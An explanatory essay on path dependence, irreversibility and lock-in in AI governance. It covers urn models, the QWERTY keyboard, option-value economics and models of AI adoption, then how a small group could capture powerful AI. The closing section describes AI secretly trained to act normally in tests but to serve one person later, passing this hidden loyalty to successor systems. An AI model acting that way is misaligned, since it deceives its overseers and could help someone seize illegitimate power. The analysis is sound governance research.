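# Path dependence and irreversibility in AI development: why outcomes that are hard to undo matter for governance

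## What do path dependence, irreversibility and lock-in mean?

Path dependence, irreversibility and lock-in are terms for ways in which earlier events limit what can happen later. They matter to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) because, according to one argument, AI may become so powerful that whoever controls it can fend off rivals, courts and voters. *Capture* occurs when a person or group gains that control, uses it for their own ends and escapes outside checks. The AI can then help them stay in charge, whereas after most other mistakes people remain free to notice the damage and repair it. So decisions about when to build such AI, and who may control it, should give extra weight to avoiding outcomes that nobody can undo.

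The argument is mostly about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can, and *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. A trained AI model is a large set of numbers, called *model weights*, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access, while others publish *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) includes the choice between secret and open weights among the early decisions that may have lasting effects on later AI systems.

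### An urn and a market

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on the order and accidents of earlier events, not only on present conditions. The usual example is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. With *r* red and *b* blue balls in the urn, the chance that the next ball is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*), so every red draw makes further red draws more likely.

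The first draw moves the red share from one half to either two thirds or one third. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, evenly split, a single draw moves the share by only about a twentieth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles down, but no one can predict beforehand where it will settle. After *n* draws, every possible number of reds drawn, from 0 to *n*, has the same probability, 1/(*n* + 1), so a nearly all-red urn is as likely as an even one. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, concluded from this that political scientists should ask when something happened as well as what happened.

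The urn is a slightly awkward example of path dependence, though. Page (2006) pointed out in *Path Dependence* that the next draw depends only on how many reds and blues have been drawn, not on their order. Three reds followed by a blue leave the same urn as a blue followed by three reds, and each sequence has a probability of 1 in 20. Page called this weaker property "phat dependence", phat being an anagram of path. Accidents in the urn still don't average out, and the argument about AI depends on that property.

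Accidents do average out in a variant that Page calls the Balancing Process, where each drawn ball goes back with a ball of the *opposite* colour. Every draw still depends on the ones before it, but the shares drift back to half and half because drawing the leading colour adds to the other one. So evidence that last year's events shaped this year's doesn't show that they will shape the long run. Jedlička similarly objects that, in two accounts of people gradually losing control to AI, feedback only reinforces the trend, with no room for strikes, political movements or other resistance that might counteract it. A company's early lead in AI could have a lasting effect, as early draws do in Pólya's urn, or fade, as they do in Page's, and we can't tell which from the lead alone.

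Both colours survive in the urn, but the economist W. Brian Arthur studied a process in which one side ends up with everything. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) considers technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. In the simplest version there are two technologies, A and B, and buyers arrive one at a time in an order that an outside observer cannot foresee. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the economics, gives a numerical example. A buyer who prefers A starts with a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, a buyer who prefers B starts with the reverse, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff for everybody.

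While the technologies are close, people buy what they like, and each new buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its extra payoff outweighs the 2 points by which some buyers would otherwise prefer B, and from then on everyone buys A. The same happens in reverse if B gets that far ahead first. Because the lead follows a random walk, one technology is certain to get that far ahead eventually (with these numbers, after 21 × 21 = 441 buyers on average). The observer can therefore be sure that one technology will take the whole market, but cannot predict which.

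Arthur (1983) argued in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the working paper behind the article, that a small tax or subsidy has no effect after the market has tipped, because the gap between the two technologies' payoffs widens with every purchase. Anyone who wants a different winner therefore has to act early, when it is still unclear that anything is at stake. Arthur also found that both technologies may share the market if the gains from adoption run out. One technology takes the whole market only if its advantages keep building for long enough to override people's own preferences.

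### The keyboard dispute

Arthur used different numbers to show that the winner can also be the worse option. Suppose A is worth 10 to every buyer at the start and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth 4 and gains 0.3. With 30 adoptions each, they would be worth the same, and with 90 each, B would be worth 31 and A 19. But each buyer considers only the current payoff, so they all choose A and no one adopts B.

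In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard as a real example of path dependence. On David's account, the designers of QWERTY arranged the letters partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming. That machine soon disappeared, but the layout survived because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices used it. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s with claims of much faster typing, was never widely adopted.

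In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Puffert, reviewing the dispute, agrees that the experiments behind the dramatic claims for the Dvorak keyboard were dubious and that retraining typists would probably never recover its cost. He notes that the studies Liebowitz and Margolis trust put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. But Liebowitz and Margolis did not answer David's explanation of how QWERTY won. Path dependence may well be the reason QWERTY became the standard, even though the resulting loss is small.

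Liebowitz and Margolis's wider objection, from 1995, is harder to answer. They argue that people can look ahead, so a bad outcome that somebody could profitably fix should not last. For example, a firm that owns technology B can sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money once B is ahead. On this view, the bad outcomes that last are those that would cost more to fix than the fix is worth, or that nobody could have foreseen, and Liebowitz and Margolis see no market failure in either. Puffert answers that foresight is normally poor with new technologies. Pierson answers that, even if they are right about markets, politics is different, because nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for one, politicians have shorter time horizons than investors, and the designers of political institutions usually make them hard to change.

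Pierson also gives the fullest account of what makes a path reinforce itself. Four of the causes come from Arthur: high set-up costs give people a reason to keep what they have already paid for, users get better at whatever they use, many things are worth more when others use them too, and people back the option they expect to win. Politics adds a cause that markets mostly lack: people can use authority to enlarge existing differences in power. For example, a party that wins office can rewrite the rules under which its opponents compete next time. This cause matters most for capture, because people who use power to keep power don't have to benefit anyone else, whereas a typewriter layout has to stay at least roughly useful to typists.

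### Degrees of irreversibility

Some writers build irreversibility into path dependence. The political scientist Margaret Levi, whom Pierson quotes, insists that path dependence must mean that "the costs of reversal are very high". Keeping the two ideas apart is clearer, since each can occur without the other. By the 1870s, North American railways widely used six different track gauges (the distance between the rails), largely through accidents of who had built which line. They converted to a common standard fairly quickly once long-distance traffic made it worthwhile, so the mix of gauges was path-dependent but reversible. The settlement of the American West may be an example of irreversibility without path dependence. Page suggests that it would have happened with or without the California gold strike, and nobody could easily have reversed it.

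Page thinks students of history neglect a theorem that connects the two ideas. If a process has a finite number of possible states, fixed rules for moving between them, and a route from any state to any other, however improbable, then its early history has no effect on its long-run pattern. Mathematicians call such a process ergodic. Anyone who claims that an event will matter forever has to say which of these conditions fails. One possibility is that the process can reach a state from which it cannot return to an earlier one.

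In the ordinary sense, a step is irreversible if undoing it is impossible or costs far more than taking it did. Irreversibility comes in degrees, and few real steps are completely final. Railways again provide examples, nearly all of them from Puffert, of how expensive or slow reversal can be. Spain kept a gauge that does not match France's because conversion would have cost an estimated $5 billion. India and Australia lived with mixed gauges for about a century before they made much progress, so for people alive at the start, the problem was effectively permanent.

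Whether an outcome can be reversed also depends on who is trying to reverse it. British railways hauled coal in small, outdated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although replacing them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. No single company could profitably make the change, because collieries owned many of the wagons, regulation protected the owners, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Modern wagons replaced them only after the state took over the coal and railway industries following the Second World War. The case counts against the stronger versions of Liebowitz and Margolis's argument, because a large and well-known waste lasted for decades. It is also mildly encouraging, because it suggests that someone who can change a system may be able to reverse an outcome that no one inside it can.

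Reversing a step also depends on whether the people able to reverse it want to. Engineers and economists rarely need to ask this, because few people want to keep inferior equipment. With political power, unwillingness may be the whole difficulty. Cost, time, ability and willingness together determine an outcome's *recoverability*, the chance that someone later corrects it and how long that takes. They also affect *option value*, the extra value of a choice that leaves people free to act on what they learn later.

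### Lock-in and persistent path dependence

Arthur used "lock-in" for a market stuck with one technology. Writers on the long-run future use the term more broadly and disagree about how to define it. The philosopher Toby Ord described it as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman rejected that wording in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They objected that it leaves unclear who would find change impossible. A dictator can change things that a subject cannot, and an AI system might have the power to make a change but be designed never to want to.

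They call a feature of the world locked in at a given time if, before that time, an informed observer would be notably uncertain how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards would consider far fewer outcomes likely. Their examples include human extinction and a future in which independent groups set off into space in different directions, so that the whole civilisation can never again coordinate. They worry most about *global value lock-in*, after which everyone with power holds values from a much narrower range than was possible before, and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They acknowledge that the definition has a weakness, because it covers both a rash ruler who freezes a first guess at the good society and a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind.

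The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition available but finds the term "lock-in" misleading because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. The term fits badly with rulers who could stop shaping society to their liking but never will, and MacAskill regards such cases as among the most important. Defining lock-in as any state that persists does not help either, because a society could keep changing within a narrow range of futures, as in an endless cycle of boom and bust. Similarly, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence, the system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country had become dominant could still matter enormously.

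MacAskill's term *persistent path dependence* covers effects that could easily have gone otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future is. The last condition excludes many cases, such as the island in Arthur's working paper, where cars arrive all at once and drivers drift by chance towards the left or the right until everyone keeps to one side. The result is accidental and might last as long as there are cars, but there is no reason to expect it to make life on the island better or worse. MacAskill wrote the essay against the view that, short of extinction, the effects of present actions fade over long enough periods, which amounts to saying that history is ergodic in Page's sense. One drawback of the broader term, which MacAskill accepts, is that no sharp line separates a lock-in event from ordinary path dependence, so people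 can always argue about whether a particular event qualifies.

An important case for governance is a ruler who could change course but never will. A law that allows a decision to be reversed does little good if the only people who can reverse it benefit from keeping it. This case also makes it hard to see the *point of no return*, the moment after which nobody can prevent or undo an outcome, whether or not anyone notices. MacAskill argues that this point could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control, because rulers who are secure for a few years can use that time to make themselves secure for longer.

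Lock-in can also preserve good things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people might want to secure some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from ever becoming permanent. They find it most plausible to build an institution that withstands every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Building such an institution might require some of the techniques a dictator would use.

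## Why does irreversibility change the best decision under uncertainty?

Someone who expects to know more later has a reason to avoid an irreversible step, because only a reversible choice lets them act on what they learn. Economists worked this out in the 1970s for decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

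*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restated the argument as a problem with two periods. Suppose a company wants to dam a wild valley, and the dam can never be removed. The dam would earn 1 in the first period. In the second, it will be worth either 6 or −4, with equal chances, depending on how valuable the valley's plants prove to be. Its average value in the second period is 1, so building now is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and building later is worth only 1. A company that looks only at these averages would build now. But if biologists will finish studying the plants before the second period starts, the company can wait and build only if the dam will be worth 6. Waiting is then worth half of 6, which is 3, so it is better than building now.

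The value of waiting was 1 in the first calculation and 3 in the second. The difference of 2 is the value of being able to act on the biologists' findings, which Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value*. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a tax on immediate development, set so that somebody who ignores future information still makes the right decision. Economists were already using "option value" for a premium that comes from disliking risk, but quasi-option value exists even for someone who cares only about averages, like the person in the example. Henry proved more generally that replacing uncertain quantities with their averages leads people to take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

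An irreversible step can still be the best choice. If the dam earned 3 in the first period, building now would be worth 4 and waiting would still be worth 3. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which people then weigh against the costs as usual. Quasi-option value is never negative, but the overall advantage of waiting can be negative, and Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note because another economist had confused the two. They also agreed with him that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and add it to a finished cost-benefit analysis, because calculating it requires an analysis that already includes what people might learn, when they might learn it, and what they would do about it.

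The proof works for all-or-nothing choices like the dam. When people can choose how much to build and each extra unit brings less benefit, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour building less at first. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one date to another. It is therefore reasonable to presume that the effect holds, though it may not in a particular case.

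### Learning by using AI

The biologists in the example finish their study whether or not anyone builds the dam. Fisher and Hanemann call this *independent learning*. In *dependent learning*, the information comes only from going ahead with development, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil. Fisher and Hanemann thought it obvious that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but that independent learning was more common in environmental decisions.

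The same distinction divides economists who write about AI. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a case in which harm from AI can be discovered only through use. In each of two periods, a planner chooses the share *x* of the economy that adopts AI. Full adoption brings a benefit *b*. With probability *µ*, AI is harmful and full adoption also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Partial adoption reduces both in proportion. The planner multiplies second-period payoffs by a discount factor *δ*, slightly below 1, because they come later.

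If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out during the first period equals the share of the economy using it, from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption. Seeing no harm lowers the planner's estimate of the risk. For example, if the planner starts with a 25% chance of harm and none appears after half the economy adopts AI, the chance falls to about 14%.

Suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9. In each period, full adoption gains 1 if AI is harmless and loses 3 if it is harmful. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI whenever *µ* was below *b*/*d*, or 0.25.

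Suppose first that adoption is reversible. Full adoption is worth *b* − *µd* on average in the first period. In the second period the planner keeps AI if it is harmless and withdraws it otherwise, so the total is

(*b* − *µd*) + *δ*(1 − *µ*)*b*.

This is positive when *µ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*), which is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. (The 2024 draft has *d* − *δb* in the denominator, which would put the limit at 0.61, but at *µ* = 0.5 the expected loss is already 0.55.) Partial adoption never does better in this case. A planner who thinks there is a 35% chance of harm expects to lose 0.4 in the first period but still goes ahead, because the chance to keep a harmless technology is worth 0.585 in the second.

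Now suppose adoption is irreversible, so that the share in the second period can't be lower than in the first. If harm appears, the planner stops expanding but is stuck with the share *x* that has already adopted. If no harm appears, and the planner is by then confident enough, the rest of the economy adopts too. The payoffs add up to

(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *µd*) + *δµ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The first part is the planner's expected payoff from adopting *x* now and everything later, without learning anything in between. The second part is the value of learning. With probability *µx*, AI is harmful and the harm is discovered, and the planner can then spare the remaining 1 − *x* of the economy a loss of *d* − *b*. Learning is therefore worth nothing if the planner adopts no AI now, because there is no signal, or if the planner adopts it everywhere, because any signal comes after the whole economy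 has adopted it.

The best share, wherever it lies between 0 and 1, is

*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *µd*)/(2*δµ*(*d* − *b*)).

The best share reaches 1 when *µ* falls to *b*/((1 + *δ*)*d* − *δb*), which is 1/6.7, or about 0.15, so full adoption is best only below that. Partial adoption is best from there up to about 0.29, where even the best share is worth nothing. As *µ* rises past that limit, the best share drops abruptly from about 41% to zero. (The draft's formula for this second limit gives 0.33, again too high for the payoffs.)

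| Prior chance of harm, *µ* | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Value | Best first-period adoption if irreversible | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | full | 1.41 | full | 1.14 |
| 0.20 | full | 0.92 | 69% | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | full | 0.675 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | full | 0.43 | none | 0 |
| 0.40 | none | 0 | none | 0 |

The middle row is the clearest case, because at *µ* = 0.25 AI breaks even on average in any period when nobody has learned anything. With reversible adoption, the planner adopts everywhere, breaks even in the first period, and has a 75% chance of keeping a technology worth 1 in the second. The discounted value is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. With irreversible adoption, full adoption is worth zero because the planner breaks even in both periods, and staying out is also worth zero. Half adoption has a positive value because it sometimes reveals harm before the planner adopts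 fully. If AI is harmful, the planner has a 50% chance of seeing the harm and losing 1.5 in the second period instead of 3, for an average loss of 2.25. The average second-period payoff is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 × 2.25 = 0.1875, or about 0.17 after discounting.

The ability to withdraw AI is therefore worth about 0.51 at this level of doubt, or about half of what a harmless technology earns in one period. Making adoption easier to reverse has a large benefit, even if no one knows beforehand whether AI is harmful.

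Irreversibility combined with learning brings the best choices of optimists and pessimists closer together. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 20% would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but keeps it out of about a third of the economy if harm may become apparent. A planner who puts the chance at 27% would adopt no AI if there were nothing to learn, but tries it in about 45% of the economy if learning is possible. In the version published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, Gans kept the broader conclusion that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, and more so if adoption is reversible.

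The best decision depends heavily on how much use it takes to learn whether a technology is harmful. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting harm rises in proportion to adoption. Fisher and Hanemann had already warned that the policy conclusions depend on this relationship. Suppose that, in the irreversible case with *µ* = 0.25, a trial in 5% of the economy were certain to expose any harm. The trial would be worth about 0.64, nearly as much as full adoption when adoption is reversible, because the planner would learn whether the technology is harmful while committing only 5% of the economy to it.

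When a decision is hard to undo, a pilot lets the decision-maker learn before committing fully. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for general readers, recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) treats a pilot as a third choice for a company deciding whether to deploy AI or wait. At limited cost, the company learns how AI works in its own organisation and can still decide against full deployment. But a small trial may miss the harms that matter most. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems innocuous at first but changes behaviour more broadly once many people use it. He raises this as a problem for laboratory tests, but a trial in 5% of the economy could miss the same effect.

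### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reached a more cautious conclusion by assuming that society learns about the risk as time passes. In their model, each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, each sector using it has a given probability of being unable to switch back, and a more capable technology does more damage. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it thinks one is, regardless of how many sectors have switched.

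A sector should switch when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. This loss is the current rate at which disaster might arrive, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the present value of everything it would then lose. Early on, the expected loss is too high for most sectors to switch. It shrinks as years pass without a disaster, and the sectors with the least to lose switch first. The pace then picks up because the most damage a sector can risk and still justify switching is roughly inversely proportional to the remaining chance of disaster, so halving a small chance allows many more sectors to switch than slightly reducing a large one.

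In their numerical example, society starts with a 20% chance of disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using AI when it strikes can't go back to the old technology. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. By their rule for updating beliefs, the chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60.

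A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows along with it. At the 4% annual discount rate Acemoglu and Lensman use, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. A short delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But in sectors where the technology would still do more good than harm after a disaster, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

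The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about all the values. The shape of the adoption path is more informative than its length. If we learn about the danger only as time passes, and not by using AI, adopting it slowly at first reduces output somewhat without losing any information.

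Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning", and it can be added to his model. In the earlier example of irreversible adoption with a 25% chance of harm, if a laboratory has an even chance of detecting harm in the first period without anybody using AI, the planner should adopt nothing and wait. Waiting is worth about 0.34, exactly twice the value of half adoption. Half adoption has the same chance of exposing the harm, but waiting is worth more because no part of the economy is stuck with the technology if the laboratory finds a problem. Waiting remains better than half adoption as long as the laboratory would catch more than a quarter of harmful technologies, though it is worth nothing if the laboratory would catch none.

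Whether a pause is cautious therefore depends on what people would learn during it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, says that "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms". Gans thinks that laboratories are unlikely to reveal what AI does to jobs, schools or public debate, because those effects depend on how people respond to it. Acemoglu and Lensman think that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they acknowledge that early adoption might teach society more, or might add to the risk. Neither side measures how fast people learn in either way. Fisher and Hanemann called this an empirical question in 1985. It is still one for AI, and the answer probably differs from harm to harm.

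With real technologies, people can learn about the dangers both by developing the technology further and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) include both kinds of learning in one model in *Technology Speed Limits*. Further development is risky because nobody can reverse the technology, while waiting delays benefits that people want sooner. Limiting development now preserves the option of halting it later. They recommend a speed limit that adapts over time, partly because it works even if the regulator doesn't know how the company learns. That is attractive if Gans may be right about some harms and Acemoglu and Lensman about others.

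These models fit capture badly, though it is the outcome that matters most to the argument about AI and irreversibility. Gans leaves the concentration of power out of his paper and doubts that learning about the technology can do much to guide policy on it. In his model, harm grows in proportion to how much of the economy uses AI, and a warning may come while most of the economy can still choose not to use AI. A group that seized power might need only a few very capable systems, and the first conclusive sign of its success might be that nobody could remove it. Learning by use would then come too late. People could still learn in other ways, for example through lab tests of whether AI systems would help someone take power illegally.

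Even if the model did apply, few experiments would be worthwhile at higher stakes. If the damage were 400 times the benefit instead of 4 times, irreversible partial adoption would not be worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeded about 0.3%.

### Policies can be irreversible too

Restrictions can also have irreversible costs, though the discussion so far has treated only the technology as irreversible. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (a 1998 working paper, published in 2000), Pindyck argued that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. Pollution can do permanent damage, so acting now brings what he calls a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to act before the evidence is in. But a power company that installs scrubbers to meet a new rule can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is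 a reason to wait. Standard cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects.

In Pindyck's simplest model, the harm done by each unit of a pollutant rises or falls at random, and a government can end all emissions by paying a one-off cost that it can't recover. If the future were certain and waiting had no value, the government should act once the present value of the harm avoided equalled the cost. Under uncertainty, it should wait until that value reaches a multiple of the cost, and the multiple grows with the uncertainty. With a discount rate of 4%, and harm that has no trend but fluctuates by about 20% a year, the multiple is 2. If the fluctuations are 40% a year, it is about 3.7.

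These numbers depend on how Pindyck set up this version of the model, so they are a weaker case for delaying regulation than they appear. Damage in the model is proportional to the amount of pollution, so there is no threshold beyond which an ecosystem collapses. A pollutant that stays in the air longer does more harm per unit, which is a reason to act sooner, but the factor itself doesn't change. Pindyck also cites the economist Charles Kolstad's work on a pollutant that never disperses. In that setting, faster learning is a reason to pollute less now if the policy has no unrecoverable costs, as Arrow and Fisher's result implies. When some of the costs are unrecoverable, uncertainty can be a reason to pollute either more or less now.

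In AI too, the irreversibility of a harm doesn't by itself justify a restriction. A licensing rule that a later government can relax does little irreversible damage, while a halt that permanently hands the lead to a less careful developer does a great deal. Anyone who defends a policy on grounds of irreversibility therefore has to compare the permanent effects it would have with those it would prevent. If the danger is capture, the money companies lose by waiting is small by comparison, and the more serious objection to delay is that it might make capture by someone else more likely.

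### When waiting has no option value

If no biologists are studying the valley, the dam's owners will know no more in the second period than they do now, so waiting only costs them a period's income. MichaelA (2023) argues more generally, in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, that delay can be better than acting now only if people will be better informed later or the action will have become more worthwhile. The information must also be able to change the decision. If the dam were worth 6 in the good case and 1 in the bad one, the owners would build it whatever the biologists found, so the study would give them no reason to wait.

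Time and money don't guarantee useful knowledge either. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a leading AI company that must finish its work by a deadline while keeping its monthly risk of catastrophe (people permanently losing control of AI) under a ceiling. In Gan's scenario, which uses judgements by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the risk from the most advanced model would be about 57 times the ceiling without further safety research. Research would have to halve that risk nearly six times to bring it under the ceiling. With all of the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take just under three months, or about 17 months in total.

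Development can last at most 30 months in this scenario, so if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the company cannot keep both promises, however it divides its computing power. Nobody has measured that productivity. AI systems already in use also pose a risk while the research goes on, so an extra month is worthwhile only if the protection gained outweighs that risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same comparison in his models of AI timing.

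Learning more has option value only if people can still act on what they learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that making a decision in stages doesn't automatically create an option. There has to be a credible right to choose later, a limit on what can be lost in the meantime, and a real decision left to make. Nuclear power shows how the choices can narrow. According to Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But light-water reactors were used in nuclear submarines, private companies built on that work, and the other designs fell behind. When the accident at Three Mile Island heightened safety fears, the response was to stop building new reactors rather than switch to a safer kind.

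In an earlier paper, Gans concludes that governments should fund several approaches to AI so that they have an alternative to switch to. But in a later paper, he argues that putting more research into the leading technology can also be worthwhile, because it may become good enough to be worth using even if harm appears. That works only if the harm is limited, since a more capable AI system does not compensate people who have lost any say over how its owners use it.

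Those who can act may also not want to, and a ruler who could change course but never will is an extreme case. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so they adopt the new technology earlier than society would choose to with the same information.

All these models have a single planner, who can always ignore information and so is never worse off for having it. When many people react to the same information, it can leave them worse off. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) analyses activities that are only just viable and whose collapse would be permanent. More precise information can then make collapse more likely, because people's reactions to it can cause the collapse. News that a rival is close to a decisive advantage in AI might have a similar effect if it led other developers to drop their precautions.

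Lastly, waiting preserves an option only if the option doesn't expire in the meantime. MichaelA points out that the benefits of an action often shrink with delay, and that people can miss their only chance to take it. For example, a government that waits for better evidence before regulating AI may lose the power to regulate it. Competition shortens the time further. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading developers stopped advancing, their closest rival would need about a year to catch up, and Gan treats that year as the longest delay the leaders' government can risk. Similarly, if another company had permission to flood the valley next year, the dam's owners could wait for the biologists' report, but the valley would be under water by the time they read it.

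## How could a small group capture powerful AI and resist removal?

A small group that captured powerful AI would be hard to remove mainly because it could do without many of the people rulers depend on. Soldiers and police use force on a ruler's behalf, officials run the government, workers keep the economy going, and taxpayers fund it all. Each group can refuse. Soldiers can stay in their barracks or join a coup, officials can stall or leak, workers can strike, and taxpayers can hide their income.

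### Why rulers have needed other people

A dictator needs the support of some people, though not everyone. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, use the term "leadership group" for the few people who make a dictatorship's most important decisions and whose support the dictator has to keep. The best-organised of them usually belong to the army or the ruling party. When President Ben Ali fled Tunisia in 2011 after weeks of protests, military and civilian leaders who had supported his rule helped move the country towards democracy. The protests probably achieved more because people inside the regime stopped defending it.

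Keeping such people loyal is difficult. The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse explains why in Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of *How Dictatorships Work*, a later book by Geddes, Wright and Frantz. Dictators must give their closest supporters enough to keep them loyal, but not so much that one of them becomes a rival. Offering future rewards isn't enough, because no independent court or parliament can make a dictator keep his promises. Supporters expect regular benefits instead, and may look for another leader if these stop.

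Taking power can require far fewer people than keeping it. Muammar al-Qaddafi seized Libya in 1969 with a small group of allies and 48 rounds of ammunition, but like any ruler he then needed an army and a civil service to govern the country. AI could make a bigger difference after a coup than during it, because a new ruler would otherwise have to win the cooperation of thousands of people who had no part in the plot.

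### What changes if AI does their work

Suppose AI systems could pilot armed drones, watch the streets, process permits and do most paid work. An order to fire on a crowd would no longer pass through officers who might refuse it. A strike would do little damage if machines produced most of the country's goods. A government that owned those machines, or taxed a few firms that owned them, could manage without most people's taxes.

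Even if AI replaced only some of a ruler's supporters, it could give the rest more reason to stay loyal. Geddes and colleagues discuss a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others in which leaders stay in office by rewarding the supporters they need at everyone else's expense, so each supporter gets more when fewer are needed. For example, $10 billion a year split among 500,000 soldiers and officials comes to $20,000 each. If AI did most of their work and the ruler needed only 5,000 people, each could receive $2 million and would have much more to lose by changing sides.

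However, each of the 5,000 would be harder to replace. An engineer who can change an AI system's instructions may be more dangerous to a ruler than a general, who has to persuade other officers to follow. Geddes and colleagues also put less weight on the size of the leadership group than on whose interests it represents and whether its members can restrain the leader. A ruler with a few powerful engineers might therefore be less secure than one with many weak ministers.

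Running a country through AI would also be difficult. Much of what soldiers, nurses and electricians do is physical, so replacing them would require building and maintaining many robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. But they expect slower progress wherever research needs expensive or slow experiments, and note that institutions can't speed up as easily as software. A ruler might therefore have AI that could plan a takeover years before having enough machines to police a country.

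AI could strengthen the check that soldiers and officials now provide. Bribes and threats against family can sway a soldier, but they wouldn't work on military AI trained to refuse unlawful orders. So AI's effect on this check depends less on how many people it replaces than on whose orders it follows and when it refuses them.

### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three routes to a takeover: AI loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. "Loyal" means only that a system serves a particular person's interests, even when that person breaks the law.

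A leader could install loyal AI openly. A president might order the army to adopt systems that obey the president's commands, arguing that a commander-in-chief is entitled to obedience. This could look harmless for years, because a system that obeys every order behaves the same as one that obeys only lawful orders until someone gives an unlawful order. By then, the soldiers who might have refused the order could have left the army.

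Someone at an AI developer could also secretly train a system to behave normally in tests and at work, but to help a particular person when an opportunity arose. The institutions using the system would not know about this hidden loyalty, so an army could install it in good faith. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and a single act of tampering might affect many later systems. However, the plotters would have to hide the tampering from colleagues and outside testers. An army that bought AI from several developers would also be harder to subvert.

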